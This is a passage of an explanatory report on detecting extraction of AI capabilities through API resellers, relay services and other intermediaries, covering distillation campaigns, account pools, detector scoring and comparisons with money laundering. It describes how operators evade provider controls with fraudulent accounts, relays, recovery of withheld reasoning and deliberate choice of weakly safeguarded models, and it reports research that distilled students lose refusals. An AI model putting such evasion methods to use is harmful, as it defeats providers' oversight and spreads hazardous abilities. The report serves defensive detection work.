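# Detecting the extraction of dangerous AI capabilities through API resellers and other intermediaries

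## How a model's abilities can be copied through its API

Model extraction means systematically querying an AI model to reproduce some of its abilities in another model. The copier needs only a large enough collection of the original model's answers, not its code or its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell these answers in bulk. Some sales go through resellers, cloud platforms and other intermediaries, so the company that answers a request may not know who sent it. Detecting extraction is therefore partly a statistical problem and partly a problem of identifying who is behind an intermediary, which banks also face when they look for money laundering.

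### What the provider records

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. To use an AI model through an API, a customer opens an account with the company that runs the model, called the provider. The customer adds a payment method and receives a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. The customer's software then sends requests over the internet, each containing the key and a prompt, and the provider's servers return an answer. A script can send thousands of requests in an hour.

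Each API request leaves a record. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies how much a provider can learn from timing alone. It assumes that the provider logs only the API key, when the request arrived, when the model finished generating, when the last of the answer left the server, and optionally the text. Real logs contain more information than this. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced three copying campaigns to particular Chinese laboratories. The company's investigators compared IP addresses (the network addresses that requests came from) and request metadata (the technical details sent with a request, apart from its text). In one campaign, they also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts.

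The text of requests and answers is the part of the record most likely to be missing, because some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists abuse of such terms as one of the ways state-linked researchers got around the company's access controls.

### From answers to a student model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes extraction when someone does it covertly and without permission.

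*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The copier assembles a list of queries $q_1, \dots, q_n$, sends each one to the teacher $\mathcal{T}$ and keeps the response $r_i = \mathcal{T}(q_i)$. The pairs of query and response make up a dataset $D$. The copier then trains the student $\mathcal{S}$ to make the teacher's responses as probable as possible, by minimising

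$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{S}; D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log P_{\mathcal{S}}\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and $r_i^{(t)}$ is the token at position $t$ of response $i$. At each position, the student assigns a probability to the token the teacher wrote there, given the query and the teacher's preceding tokens. A probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the total, and a probability of 90% adds about 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights in small steps to reduce the total. An API is enough for this because the formula uses nothing from the teacher except its text.

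Even a small dataset can improve a small student model. Khilar reports that a model with 360 million parameters gained 10.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on 3,000 question and answer pairs from a campaign that sent problems from a public maths dataset. The gain fell to 2.2 points when the campaign used real users' prompts, tilted towards the useful topic. Actual campaigns are much larger. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a single company.

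Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace makes good training data because the student can imitate the steps as well as the result. Several providers now return only the answer or a short summary of the reasoning, and copiers have worked hard to recover the rest. Withholding the trace may protect less than hoped. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter student on 5,000 coding examples from a Claude model. The student scored 64.6% on HumanEval+, a programming test, when trained on Claude's own traces, and 68.3% when trained on the same answers with reasoning written by a different model. Wang ran each condition once, and the student trained on Claude's traces dropped to 33.5% midway through training before recovering, so the four-point difference is little evidence that the substitute reasoning was better. The result does show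 that the answers were still useful for training without the original reasoning.

Anthropic found copying campaigns that used Claude to grade responses or to produce tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. A provider that looks only for long runs of exam-style questions would miss these requests.

### Why the copy can be more dangerous than the original

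Some of a provider's safeguards are in the model itself, which has learned in training to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as classifiers that check requests and answers, identity checks, and account bans. A student model gets none of these surrounding safeguards, because they never leave the provider's systems. The evidence on whether it learns the refusals is more mixed than providers' statements suggest.

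Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer when an unauthorised laboratory distils its models. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but some academic work suggests the same. *DART* (2026), which deals with the narrow problem of teaching a model when demographic differences are relevant to a question, reports that a student model learned its teacher's reasoning without the implicit constraints that kept the teacher's outputs safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models on harmless instructions and measured how often each complied with harmful requests before and after. A Llama model's compliance rate rose from 12% to 40% on one set of harmful requests, and a Gemma model's rose from 16% to 51% on another. Formatting the training data differently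 made most of the increases much smaller.

That experiment is limited evidence about extraction for two reasons. First, the teacher supplied its full probabilities for each next token, a richer signal than the text an API customer usually receives. Second, ordinary training on reference answers, with no teacher, did about as much damage to the Gemma model (53%). Further training of any kind seems able to weaken refusals, so the copying itself may not be the cause, but the student's refusals are weaker either way.

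There is also evidence that students partly inherit their teacher's attitude to harm. In *Imprinting* (2026), students of a harm-accepting teacher stayed less cautious than students of the unmodified version of the same model, even after extra safety training. A cautious teacher may likewise pass on some of its caution, so "do not transfer" is probably too strong. But the people who train the student do not have to preserve that caution, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. Once a company publishes such a model's weights, no provider can withdraw it.

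Training on a model's harmless answers can transfer some of its harmful abilities. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that an open model trained on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks. Kaunismaa and colleagues' slides on the same work describe open models as willing but weak, safeguarded frontier models as strong but hard to turn to harmful ends, and the distilled open model as willing and strong, though "stronger" would be fairer with 40% of the gap closed. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject. A provider therefore cannot protect its models' most dangerous abilities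 from being copied just by watching for dangerous questions.

### The chain between the customer and the model

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which their makers do not offer in China. The tenants advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. A transfer station is an unauthorised reseller of this kind, which forwards requests through accounts it controls. Transfer stations are one type of intermediary, a party that passes other people's requests to a provider. Most intermediaries are lawful, including cloud platforms, aggregators that offer many models through one connection, and applications with a language model inside them. The end customer is the person or organisation whose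 request the intermediary forwards. An account pool is the set of accounts that one operator controls and spreads requests across.

| Link | What happens there | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| End customer to intermediary | The customer signs up, pays and sends a request | Only the text, if the intermediary forwards it unchanged |
| Intermediary to account pool | Software picks the account that will carry the request | Nothing directly; timing across accounts may give the pattern away |
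| Account pool to provider | The request arrives under one account's key | Key, registration details, payment method, network address, times, and text unless a contract rules out storing it |
| Provider back to end customer | The answer returns through the same hands, and any of them can keep a copy | Nothing after the answer leaves the server |

Khilar summarizes the second row as "The provider sees keys, never workers." Much of the third row describes the intermediary, and some of it may be false, since transfer stations open accounts with invented identities and stolen cards. One account that Anthropic investigated had a randomly generated email address and sent tens of thousands of messages within days. It was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the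 smallpox virus.

Anthropic reports that some proxy operators saved their users' exchanges without telling them and sold the transcripts to AI laboratories. The extractor may therefore be the end customer, the intermediary, or a buyer who never sent a request.

Operators can also use several chains at once. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which describes companies that spread their requests over providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and transfer stations so that no single firm would see all of them. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI likewise reports that Chinese companies use networks of unauthorised resellers to evade its controls.

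### How to score a detector

A single request seldom shows whether someone is trying to copy a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something like it, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. For this reason, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whether a batch of requests, called a traffic window, departs as a whole from ordinary use.

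Any such test misses some extraction and flags some innocent use. Its detection rate is the fraction of windows or accounts containing extraction that it flags, and its false positive rate is the fraction of innocent ones that it flags. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to an extraction campaign. A test that flags 80 of the 100 has a detection rate of 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 9,900 innocent accounts, its false positive rate is 1%, and more than half of the 179 flagged accounts are innocent. With the same detection rate and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test would flag about ten innocent accounts, and nearly nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to the campaign. Khilar cites one provider's claim to have achieved a false positive rate below 0.1%.

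A test's false positive rate can be low per window but unacceptably high per customer. If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent windows and runs every week on the same innocent account, it has about a 41% chance of flagging that account at least once in a year, assuming the weekly errors are independent.

### The comparison with money laundering

Banks deal with a similar chain in money laundering, the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise their origin. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) divides it into three stages. Placement moves the money away from its direct association with the crime, for instance when a drug dealer's cash goes into bank accounts. Layering disguises the trail, typically through a series of transactions. Integration returns the money to the criminal, apparently from a legitimate source. In practice, the stages can overlap. UNODC gives the example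 of helpers who deposit drug money in small amounts and then transfer it to a shell company as payment for services, which combines placement and layering. Other schemes repeat a stage or leave one out.

Extraction through intermediaries resembles money laundering. A bank in the middle of a laundering chain often knows little more than which account sent the money and which account receives it, and an AI provider knows which key sent the request. In both cases, someone has arranged the chain so that each firm's own link looks ordinary, and the records that would identify the source belong to other firms, some of which would rather not share them. The stages also match loosely. False accounts correspond to placement, the relay through resellers and pools to layering, and the sale of a student model under its maker's own name to integration. The comparison is weakest in what moves along the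 chain, because a payment is mostly an amount, while a request carries its whole text. The valuable part of extraction is the answer, which travels in the opposite direction from the request.

A provider first has to learn how resellers and platforms hide the end customer, and decide which traffic would count as dangerous extraction, since most distillation is ordinary business. It can then link accounts that share an operator, separate the customers behind them, compare one account's queries with ordinary use, and search pooled traffic for a small extraction stream. If the requests have crossed several layers, the provider has to trace them back, and methods for tracing layered money may help. It still has to turn an alert from any of these steps into a finding that would justify action. Intermediaries can then be held responsible for their customers, and the provider needs to check whether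 its own response worked.

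## How resellers and platforms hide the end customer

Ordinary business arrangements can keep a provider from knowing who its end customers are. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud signs its contract with Amazon, and a student who uses a study app built on GPT has an account with the app's maker but none with OpenAI. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects each connection separately, and that the intermediary decrypts the customer's request before forwarding it. The intermediary can therefore read the text, change it, or send it to a different model from the one the customer chose.

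### What each kind of intermediary passes on

| Intermediary | What reaches the provider | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud platform | Traffic that the platform keeps separate for each business it bills | The business's contract and payment details, and the people using its account |
| Aggregator | The text, under the aggregator's key or one the customer supplies | Sign-up details, payment and network address, and often which requests share a customer |
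| Application | The text, usually inside the application's own instructions, under the application's key | Who the users are and what they do with the answers |
| Transfer station | The text, possibly edited, under a key from an account pool | Everything about the customer, including the country; the account's own details may be false |

Cloud platforms hide the least about the end customer because they know which businesses they bill, but they still hide some detail. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company buying directly from Anthropic can divide its traffic into up to 100 workspaces, and that Anthropic stores reusable text separately for each. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud separate this text only by organisation, so when the organisation is a reseller, its customers' text is not separated.

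Aggregators handle a large volume of traffic. OpenRouter, for example, reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users. A provider can recognise customers who supply their own provider key, but the rest share the aggregator's credentials.

Sun and colleagues devised a test of whether a provider keeps an intermediary's customers apart. Providers cache their processing of long prompts and charge less when a customer sends the same opening text again. Each response includes the number of tokens read from the cache. Suppose Alice and Bob have separate accounts at one intermediary. Alice sends a long random text that nobody has sent before, and Bob then sends the same text. If Bob's response shows cached tokens, the provider has treated them as one customer for caching. Alice repeats her text to confirm that the cache was working, and Bob sends an unrelated text, which should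 produce no cached tokens.

The researchers examined five open-source gateways, programs that forward customers' requests to providers. None tied customers to separate provider credentials by default. When customers shared a credential, every gateway let one customer read another's cache at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, one customer could read another's cache for 12 of the 28 model listings tested. The test covers only the identity that the cache uses, so a provider might still receive other information about who is asking.

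An intermediary could fix much of this by attaching a label derived from the customer's account to every request. The label would distinguish customers without naming them, and Sun and colleagues estimate that it would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. It works only if every later intermediary preserves it. When the researchers placed one gateway behind another, the inner gateway could overwrite the label and make the customers indistinguishable again.

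When people reach a model through an application, the provider also can't see how the answers are used. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in any single conversation showed that the users thought they were talking to real people. An application that saved the model's answers to train another model could look just as ordinary.

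Another application served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Its operator routed the traffic through the United States and used a zero data retention service. The operator also built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic therefore could not see who the researchers were, and some of their most sensitive requests never reached it.

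### How transfer stations get accounts and set prices

In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) describes transfer stations as the middle of a longer supply chain. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk. Other suppliers provide the phone numbers, payment cards and network connections that make an account look foreign, and some supply forged or borrowed identities for providers that ask for documents. The transfer station replaces accounts in its pool as the provider bans them. Its customers include individual developers, companies and smaller resellers. Few participants run more than one or two links of this chain, so the suppliers and customers remain after a ban, and Qian reports that a new proxy can be running within hours.

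Resellers charge far less than the official prices. Qian puts the usual rate at one yuan per dollar of official usage, a discount of 70% to 90%. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes cheaper offers, including $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about two US cents per dollar. The ten cheapest services Lenhard tracks have median discounts between 94.1% and 97.8%.

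Some of the discount comes from exploiting the provider's pricing. Operators collect free trial credits, resell unused quota, or divide a flat-rate subscription among several people who would each pay far more at the API's per-token rates. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing, though Qian could not establish what share of the supply they make up. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. The agencies advise providers to watch for accounts with far more usage than expected for their subscription.

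Customers usually pay through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, surveyed 100 services and found that 40% also accept cryptocurrency (*How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models*, 2026).

### Cheaper models under a famous name

A transfer station can also save money by delivering a cheaper model than the one it advertises. In March 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published *Real Money, Fake Models*, the first systematic audit of this practice. They use "shadow API" to mean a service that sells access to restricted models on its own credentials, reaches customers in blocked regions and does not disclose its route to the provider. To find such services, they searched the code behind papers from two 2024 AI conferences for unofficial API addresses. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated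 this until they found no new ones. They found 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers.

The researchers checked the identity of the models at only three of the 17 services, all popular ones. They requested eight models from each, which gave 24 combinations of service and model, or endpoints. A program called LLMmap sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the answers most resembled a model other than the one advertised. At three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. In tests on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-flag rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average.

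Of the 11 failures, four matched a model from a different developer, two matched DeepSeek's ordinary model when the customer had asked for its reasoning model, and five matched a different version or size from the same family, occasionally a better one. Many of the failures did not involve passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. For example, one service charged seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers resembled those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

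LLMmap is also better at detecting a difference from the official model than at identifying the replacement. It matched two services' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small should have done much worse. All three services passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

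Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and a different part of the market. They tested 20 services that sell GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, have English websites, and take cards or PayPal. They asked questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, and for seven of them the finding changed from a measurable difference to none, or the reverse.

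Substitution mainly harms customers, but it also affects what a provider can detect. Requests that a reseller diverts to a cheaper model never reach the provider, which may therefore see only part of what an end customer asked, and that part can change from week to week. The requests that do arrive may also contain text the customer never wrote. Five of the services that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted for the same request. The researchers could not tell whether the services had added hidden instructions or had only inflated the count. If the services did add instructions, requests from unrelated customers would share thousands of words.

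### What the relay server counts measure

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of internet scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. The published details cover only the first group, in which 9,456 servers ran sub2api, a free program for pooling AI accounts, and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service.

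Both figures count servers, not businesses, accounts or customers. One operator can run many servers, and anyone can download the software and run a relay for private use. Qian mentions Chinese developers who built their own relays to keep commercial operators from reading their prompts. If the larger figure is a running total, it may also include servers that have since closed. The counts show that relays are common and widely dispersed (the first group spans 457 networks), but they cannot show how many commercial transfer stations exist.

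The traffic data are more informative about how the relays are used, but they cover only some of them. Over eight days in late August 2026, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in one cluster, about 13 per relay. Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 GB and downloading 1.4 GB. Markovic reports that this much uploading could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. It is equally consistent with ordinary programming work, because a coding agent typically resends the conversation so far, including the files it has read, with every new request. Team Cymru could not see the prompts or answers, so it could not confirm any distillation.

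### When the intermediary is the extractor

Transfer station operators can save the exchanges that pass through their services. Exchanges with coding agents are especially useful as training data because they contain real engineering problems, the model's attempts at them, and often the user's confirmation that a solution worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that operators use cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. When Qian wrote in spring 2026, nobody had verified that operators were selling logs systematically. That June, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relay services. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) lists illicit data trading among the ministry's concerns.

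According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used Claude through applications or routing services that logged the exchanges and sold them. SenseTime therefore did not need to send Claude any requests for that part of its training data.

Anthropic reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many individual users send. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and then used further requests to recover the reasoning that Claude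 had withheld.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same but selected which customers' requests to forward. It looked for people using its models through outside coding tools and relayed some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026 but does not say how many were relayed customer requests.

Xiaomi saved customers' conversations and coding sessions with its MiMo model and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. It sent more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April 2026. Many of the sessions came from people who used MiMo through third-party routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Most of the replaying began as a free trial of MiMo was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect material.

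The evidence of MiniMax's purpose is weaker. Anthropic found that MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with none from MiniMax or other Chinese developers. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to harvest users' exchanges with the models. But a business that sells blocked American models to Chinese customers has little reason to offer Chinese models, which those customers can buy directly. The hidden ownership is more suspicious than the product list, but neither shows what MiniMax did with the exchanges.

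These accounts come from Anthropic, which is both the injured party and a competitor of the companies it accuses. It says it is highly confident in its attributions but publishes little of the evidence for them. The six companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse of distillation include Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime.

### What proxied traffic is evidence of

Anthropic and the White House have both described networks of proxy accounts as something Chinese laboratories use to extract American models. Qian objects that these laboratories are a handful of customers in a much larger trade, which operates openly on shopping and messaging sites. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists use it because the official services block them, refuse their bank cards or cost too much.

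The shadow API audit supports this view with figures collected for another purpose. In its starting sample of conference papers, 92 projects called language models through an API, and 21 of them (almost 23%) used at least one shadow API. Peer-reviewed venues accepted 116 of the 187 papers found in the full search. Anthropic's own investigations also support this view, for example in the case of the shared relay behind the orthopoxvirus application.

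Other possible signs of extraction also fit ordinary demand. Chainalysis found that payments to proxy services from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise in the days after American companies release new models. Both a laboratory extracting capabilities and an ordinary programmer would want early access to a new model, and Chainalysis acknowledges that it cannot confirm the cause from its data.

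Qian's argument is about customers, but a provider also has to consider requests, because a few very large customers could send most of them even if nearly all customers were innocent. Qian relied on informal conversations and public material and did not measure traffic. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign, at its peak, sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Neither Qian nor Anthropic gives a total for the whole market, so the share of proxied traffic that is extraction is unknown.

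A detector should therefore assess whether an account belongs to a relay separately from whether its traffic contains extraction. Suppose that one in every 200 customers behind a group of relays is collecting training data. A provider that labelled all of them extractors would be wrong about 199 out of 200. It could still close the accounts, because unauthorised resale breaks its terms whatever the customers are doing. Anthropic's systems can respond to signs of resale by asking the account holder to verify their identity, even without a finding of extraction. Relay traffic is worth examining more closely for extraction, but the provider then has to separate the customers who share the relay's accounts.

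Relay and replay are also hard to detect by testing the queries, because most such tests look for requests that differ from ordinary use, and the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded were ordinary ones from real users. Khilar's small experiment suggests that such prompts teach a student model less than well-chosen ones, though a company with millions of customers can make up for this with volume. The processing that follows is easier to recognise. Moonshot had to send additional requests to recover Claude's reasoning, and Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct the users' programming environments and grade answers, which few of the original users would have asked for. A buyer of finished transcripts, as SenseTime was, may send no such requests. In that case, the intermediary and the vendor hold the records that would reveal the sale, and the provider does not.

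## Deciding which traffic counts as dangerous extraction

A provider needs a written definition of extraction before it searches relay traffic for it. Suppose two analysts read the same traffic window, in which one account asks Claude to grade 20,000 answers to programming problems. One calls it extraction because graded answers make good training data, while the other thinks a software company is testing its own product. Until the provider has a rule that settles such cases, it can't calculate a detection rate or a false positive rate, since both depend on knowing which windows contain extraction.

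OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to help train or improve another model. Anthropic's narrower definition also requires the campaign to be covert and "industrial-scale". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, instead describes what is permitted, counting distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or under a permissive licence. A student who openly trained a small model on 5,000 of Claude's answers, against the terms of service, would probably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Neither company's definition specifies a number of requests or depends on whether the copied ability is dangerous.

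### Three kinds of traffic that are easy to confuse

Most of the campaigns that providers describe harvest general reasoning. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text markers before answering. The tasks included software engineering, low-level code and long multi-step work. Traffic like this repeats one instruction across many subjects. Zhipu, a Chinese company that trades abroad as Z.ai, sent Claude's captured reasoning back to Claude to be tidied up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 of these exchanges in ten days in June 2026. A provider that stores its answers could look for such requests by checking whether incoming text matches something its own model wrote earlier.

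Traffic that extracts a hazardous skill directly looks narrower. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu turned public datasets of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden string. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The company that supplied the solutions would have seen a long series of hacking problems in one format, each with an answer that a computer could check. Anthropic would have seen mostly grading requests, which a detector that flagged only requests to hack something could have missed.

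Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, which has stronger safeguards against cyber misuse, but gave up when those safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees continued harvesting from Opus 4.6 and the other company's model, which Anthropic says they chose specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

It is hard to say how much Zhipu gained. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and that Z.ai attributes the skill to practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. That explanation is compatible with Anthropic's, because such practice needs challenges, solutions and a grader. But it means the score doesn't measure what Zhipu copied. As a precaution, Z.ai delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks and gave early access only to selected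 security partners.

In the remaining kind of traffic, a relay carries requests from a person who wants help with a dangerous project and is not training a student model. Anthropic describes two cases in biology. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus. Under the proposal, a military institute would alter the virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The investigation that followed uncovered the resale platform for life scientists described earlier. Many of the platform's customers were virologists at civilian and military institutions, and it returned after a ban. The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude later gave editorial help with its research documents.

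In the other case, the classifier did not block the orthopoxvirus grant application that came through a shared relay. Claude Opus 5 helped with the whole application, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. The stated aim was to weaken the virus by removing a gene that helps it escape the immune system. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that function. It does not claim that the scientists in either case intended harm.

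A project like these produces little traffic, and each request follows from the last, as when a person asks for a draft, then a correction, then asks a question about the correction. A test for extraction would probably find nothing, because the requests share no template and nobody is collecting answers in bulk. Any harm would come from what the customer does with a particular answer. A safeguard against misuse has to address that harm, and it can act on a single request.

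The same requests can belong to more than one of these kinds. If the relay operator saved the orthopoxvirus exchange and sold it to an AI laboratory, one customer's grant application would also become training data for a student model. A provider should therefore label each stream of requests by its use and allow an account to carry several labels.

### Dangerous ability from harmless exchanges

Anthropic found that exchanges on non-hazardous subjects can also transfer hazardous abilities. This suggests that a provider can't concentrate only on Zhipu's kind of harvesting and treat the copying of general reasoning as a purely commercial problem. But Anthropic reports the result in a single sentence and does not give the size of the effect or describe the experiment's design.

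The most detailed support comes from an experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, in which training on harmless answers made an open model better at hazardous chemistry. The effect grew with the amount of training data and with the ability of the model that supplied the answers. Almost any good training data might improve a weak model, but the second result suggests that some of the danger comes from the model supplying the answers. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so this evidence is only partly independent.

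OpenAI makes a related case in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those that received exact reasoning traces did better than those that received summaries, and OpenAI is concerned that the ability would carry over to attacks. This is weaker evidence than a gain from unrelated exchanges would be, because defensive and offensive security overlap so much. OpenAI also has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

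Research from outside the large providers supports the general mechanism but does not test dangerous abilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models on questions from several benchmarks, then trained students on the teachers' answers to other tasks. Every student improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including students that saw only number sequences written by the teacher. However, those teachers had just been trained on the test questions, which is very different from a frontier model passing on laboratory skill.

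*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studies how a behavioral tendency, rather than an ability, passes from a teacher model to its students. Even after the researchers filtered the training data, students of an unsafe teacher behaved unsafely more often, by 34 percentage points in one setting and by 20 points over a comparable control in another. The results varied a lot between training runs. The researchers conclude that filtering the training data is not a sufficient safety control, and they recommend testing how the teacher and the student behave.

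This evidence makes it likely that harmless exchanges can transfer some hazardous ability, but the size of the effect in biology and cyber security is uncertain. We would also expect some transfer because difficult work in either field requires planning, finding errors and keeping track of a long task, all of which a student model can learn from software engineering.

A filter for dangerous topics does little to stop a student model from learning general reasoning. Suppose a campaign collects a million exchanges, of which 0.5% concern biology or cyber security. A perfect filter would remove 5,000 exchanges and leave 995,000, which would still contain nearly everything the student model could learn about reasoning. The filter would still be worth having, since it would block the most direct route to a hazardous skill and might catch individual misuse. But a provider that counted only exchanges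 on flagged topics would record this campaign as almost harmless.

### Innocent traffic that looks like extraction

If topic is a poor guide, a detector has to rely more on the form and volume of requests, but many honest customers also send large numbers of similar ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that the common extraction methods, such as having a model grade answers or write practice problems, also have benign uses. For grading, it suggests that an honest developer mostly needs the score, while an extractor asks the model to explain its whole method of judging. This is only a tendency, because a careful developer may also want explanations to check the grader.

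| Innocent use | Why it looks like extraction | What usually separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | Thousands of exam-style questions in one format | The set is finite, the run stops when the set is finished, and the questions come from the test portion of a dataset |
| Permitted synthetic data | The customer really is collecting answers to train a model | A contract or written permission, and an account in the customer's own name |
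| Bulk document work | One instruction repeated over thousands of inputs | The inputs are the customer's own documents, and the answers are short extracts or summaries |
| Coding agent | Long sessions, heavy use and requests at all hours | Each request contains the result of acting on the previous answer, and the work stays with a few projects |

Volume alone can't decide a case, as the benchmark row shows. A company comparing several models could easily send as many questions in an afternoon as Khilar used to train a small student model. Traffic from coding agents is even harder to classify, because laboratories want to copy exactly this kind of work. A provider can sometimes detect a replayed session, since its next message was fixed in advance and may not fit the answer Claude has just given. If a laboratory runs new tasks in a real programming environment, there is no such mismatch, and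 the provider would have to look for other signs, such as hundreds of unrelated projects under one operator or many attempts at the same task.

Some projects are distillation by any definition but shouldn't count as dangerous extraction. The University of Virginia's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026) describes an effort to summarize scientific papers more cheaply, because models such as Claude Opus write good summaries but cost too much to use on a whole literature. The project would send thousands of papers with the same instruction and use the answers to train another model. But the university describes the project on its own website, and the skill is narrow and harmless. The provider could settle whether the contract permits the work by writing to the researchers.

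### Where legitimate distillation ends

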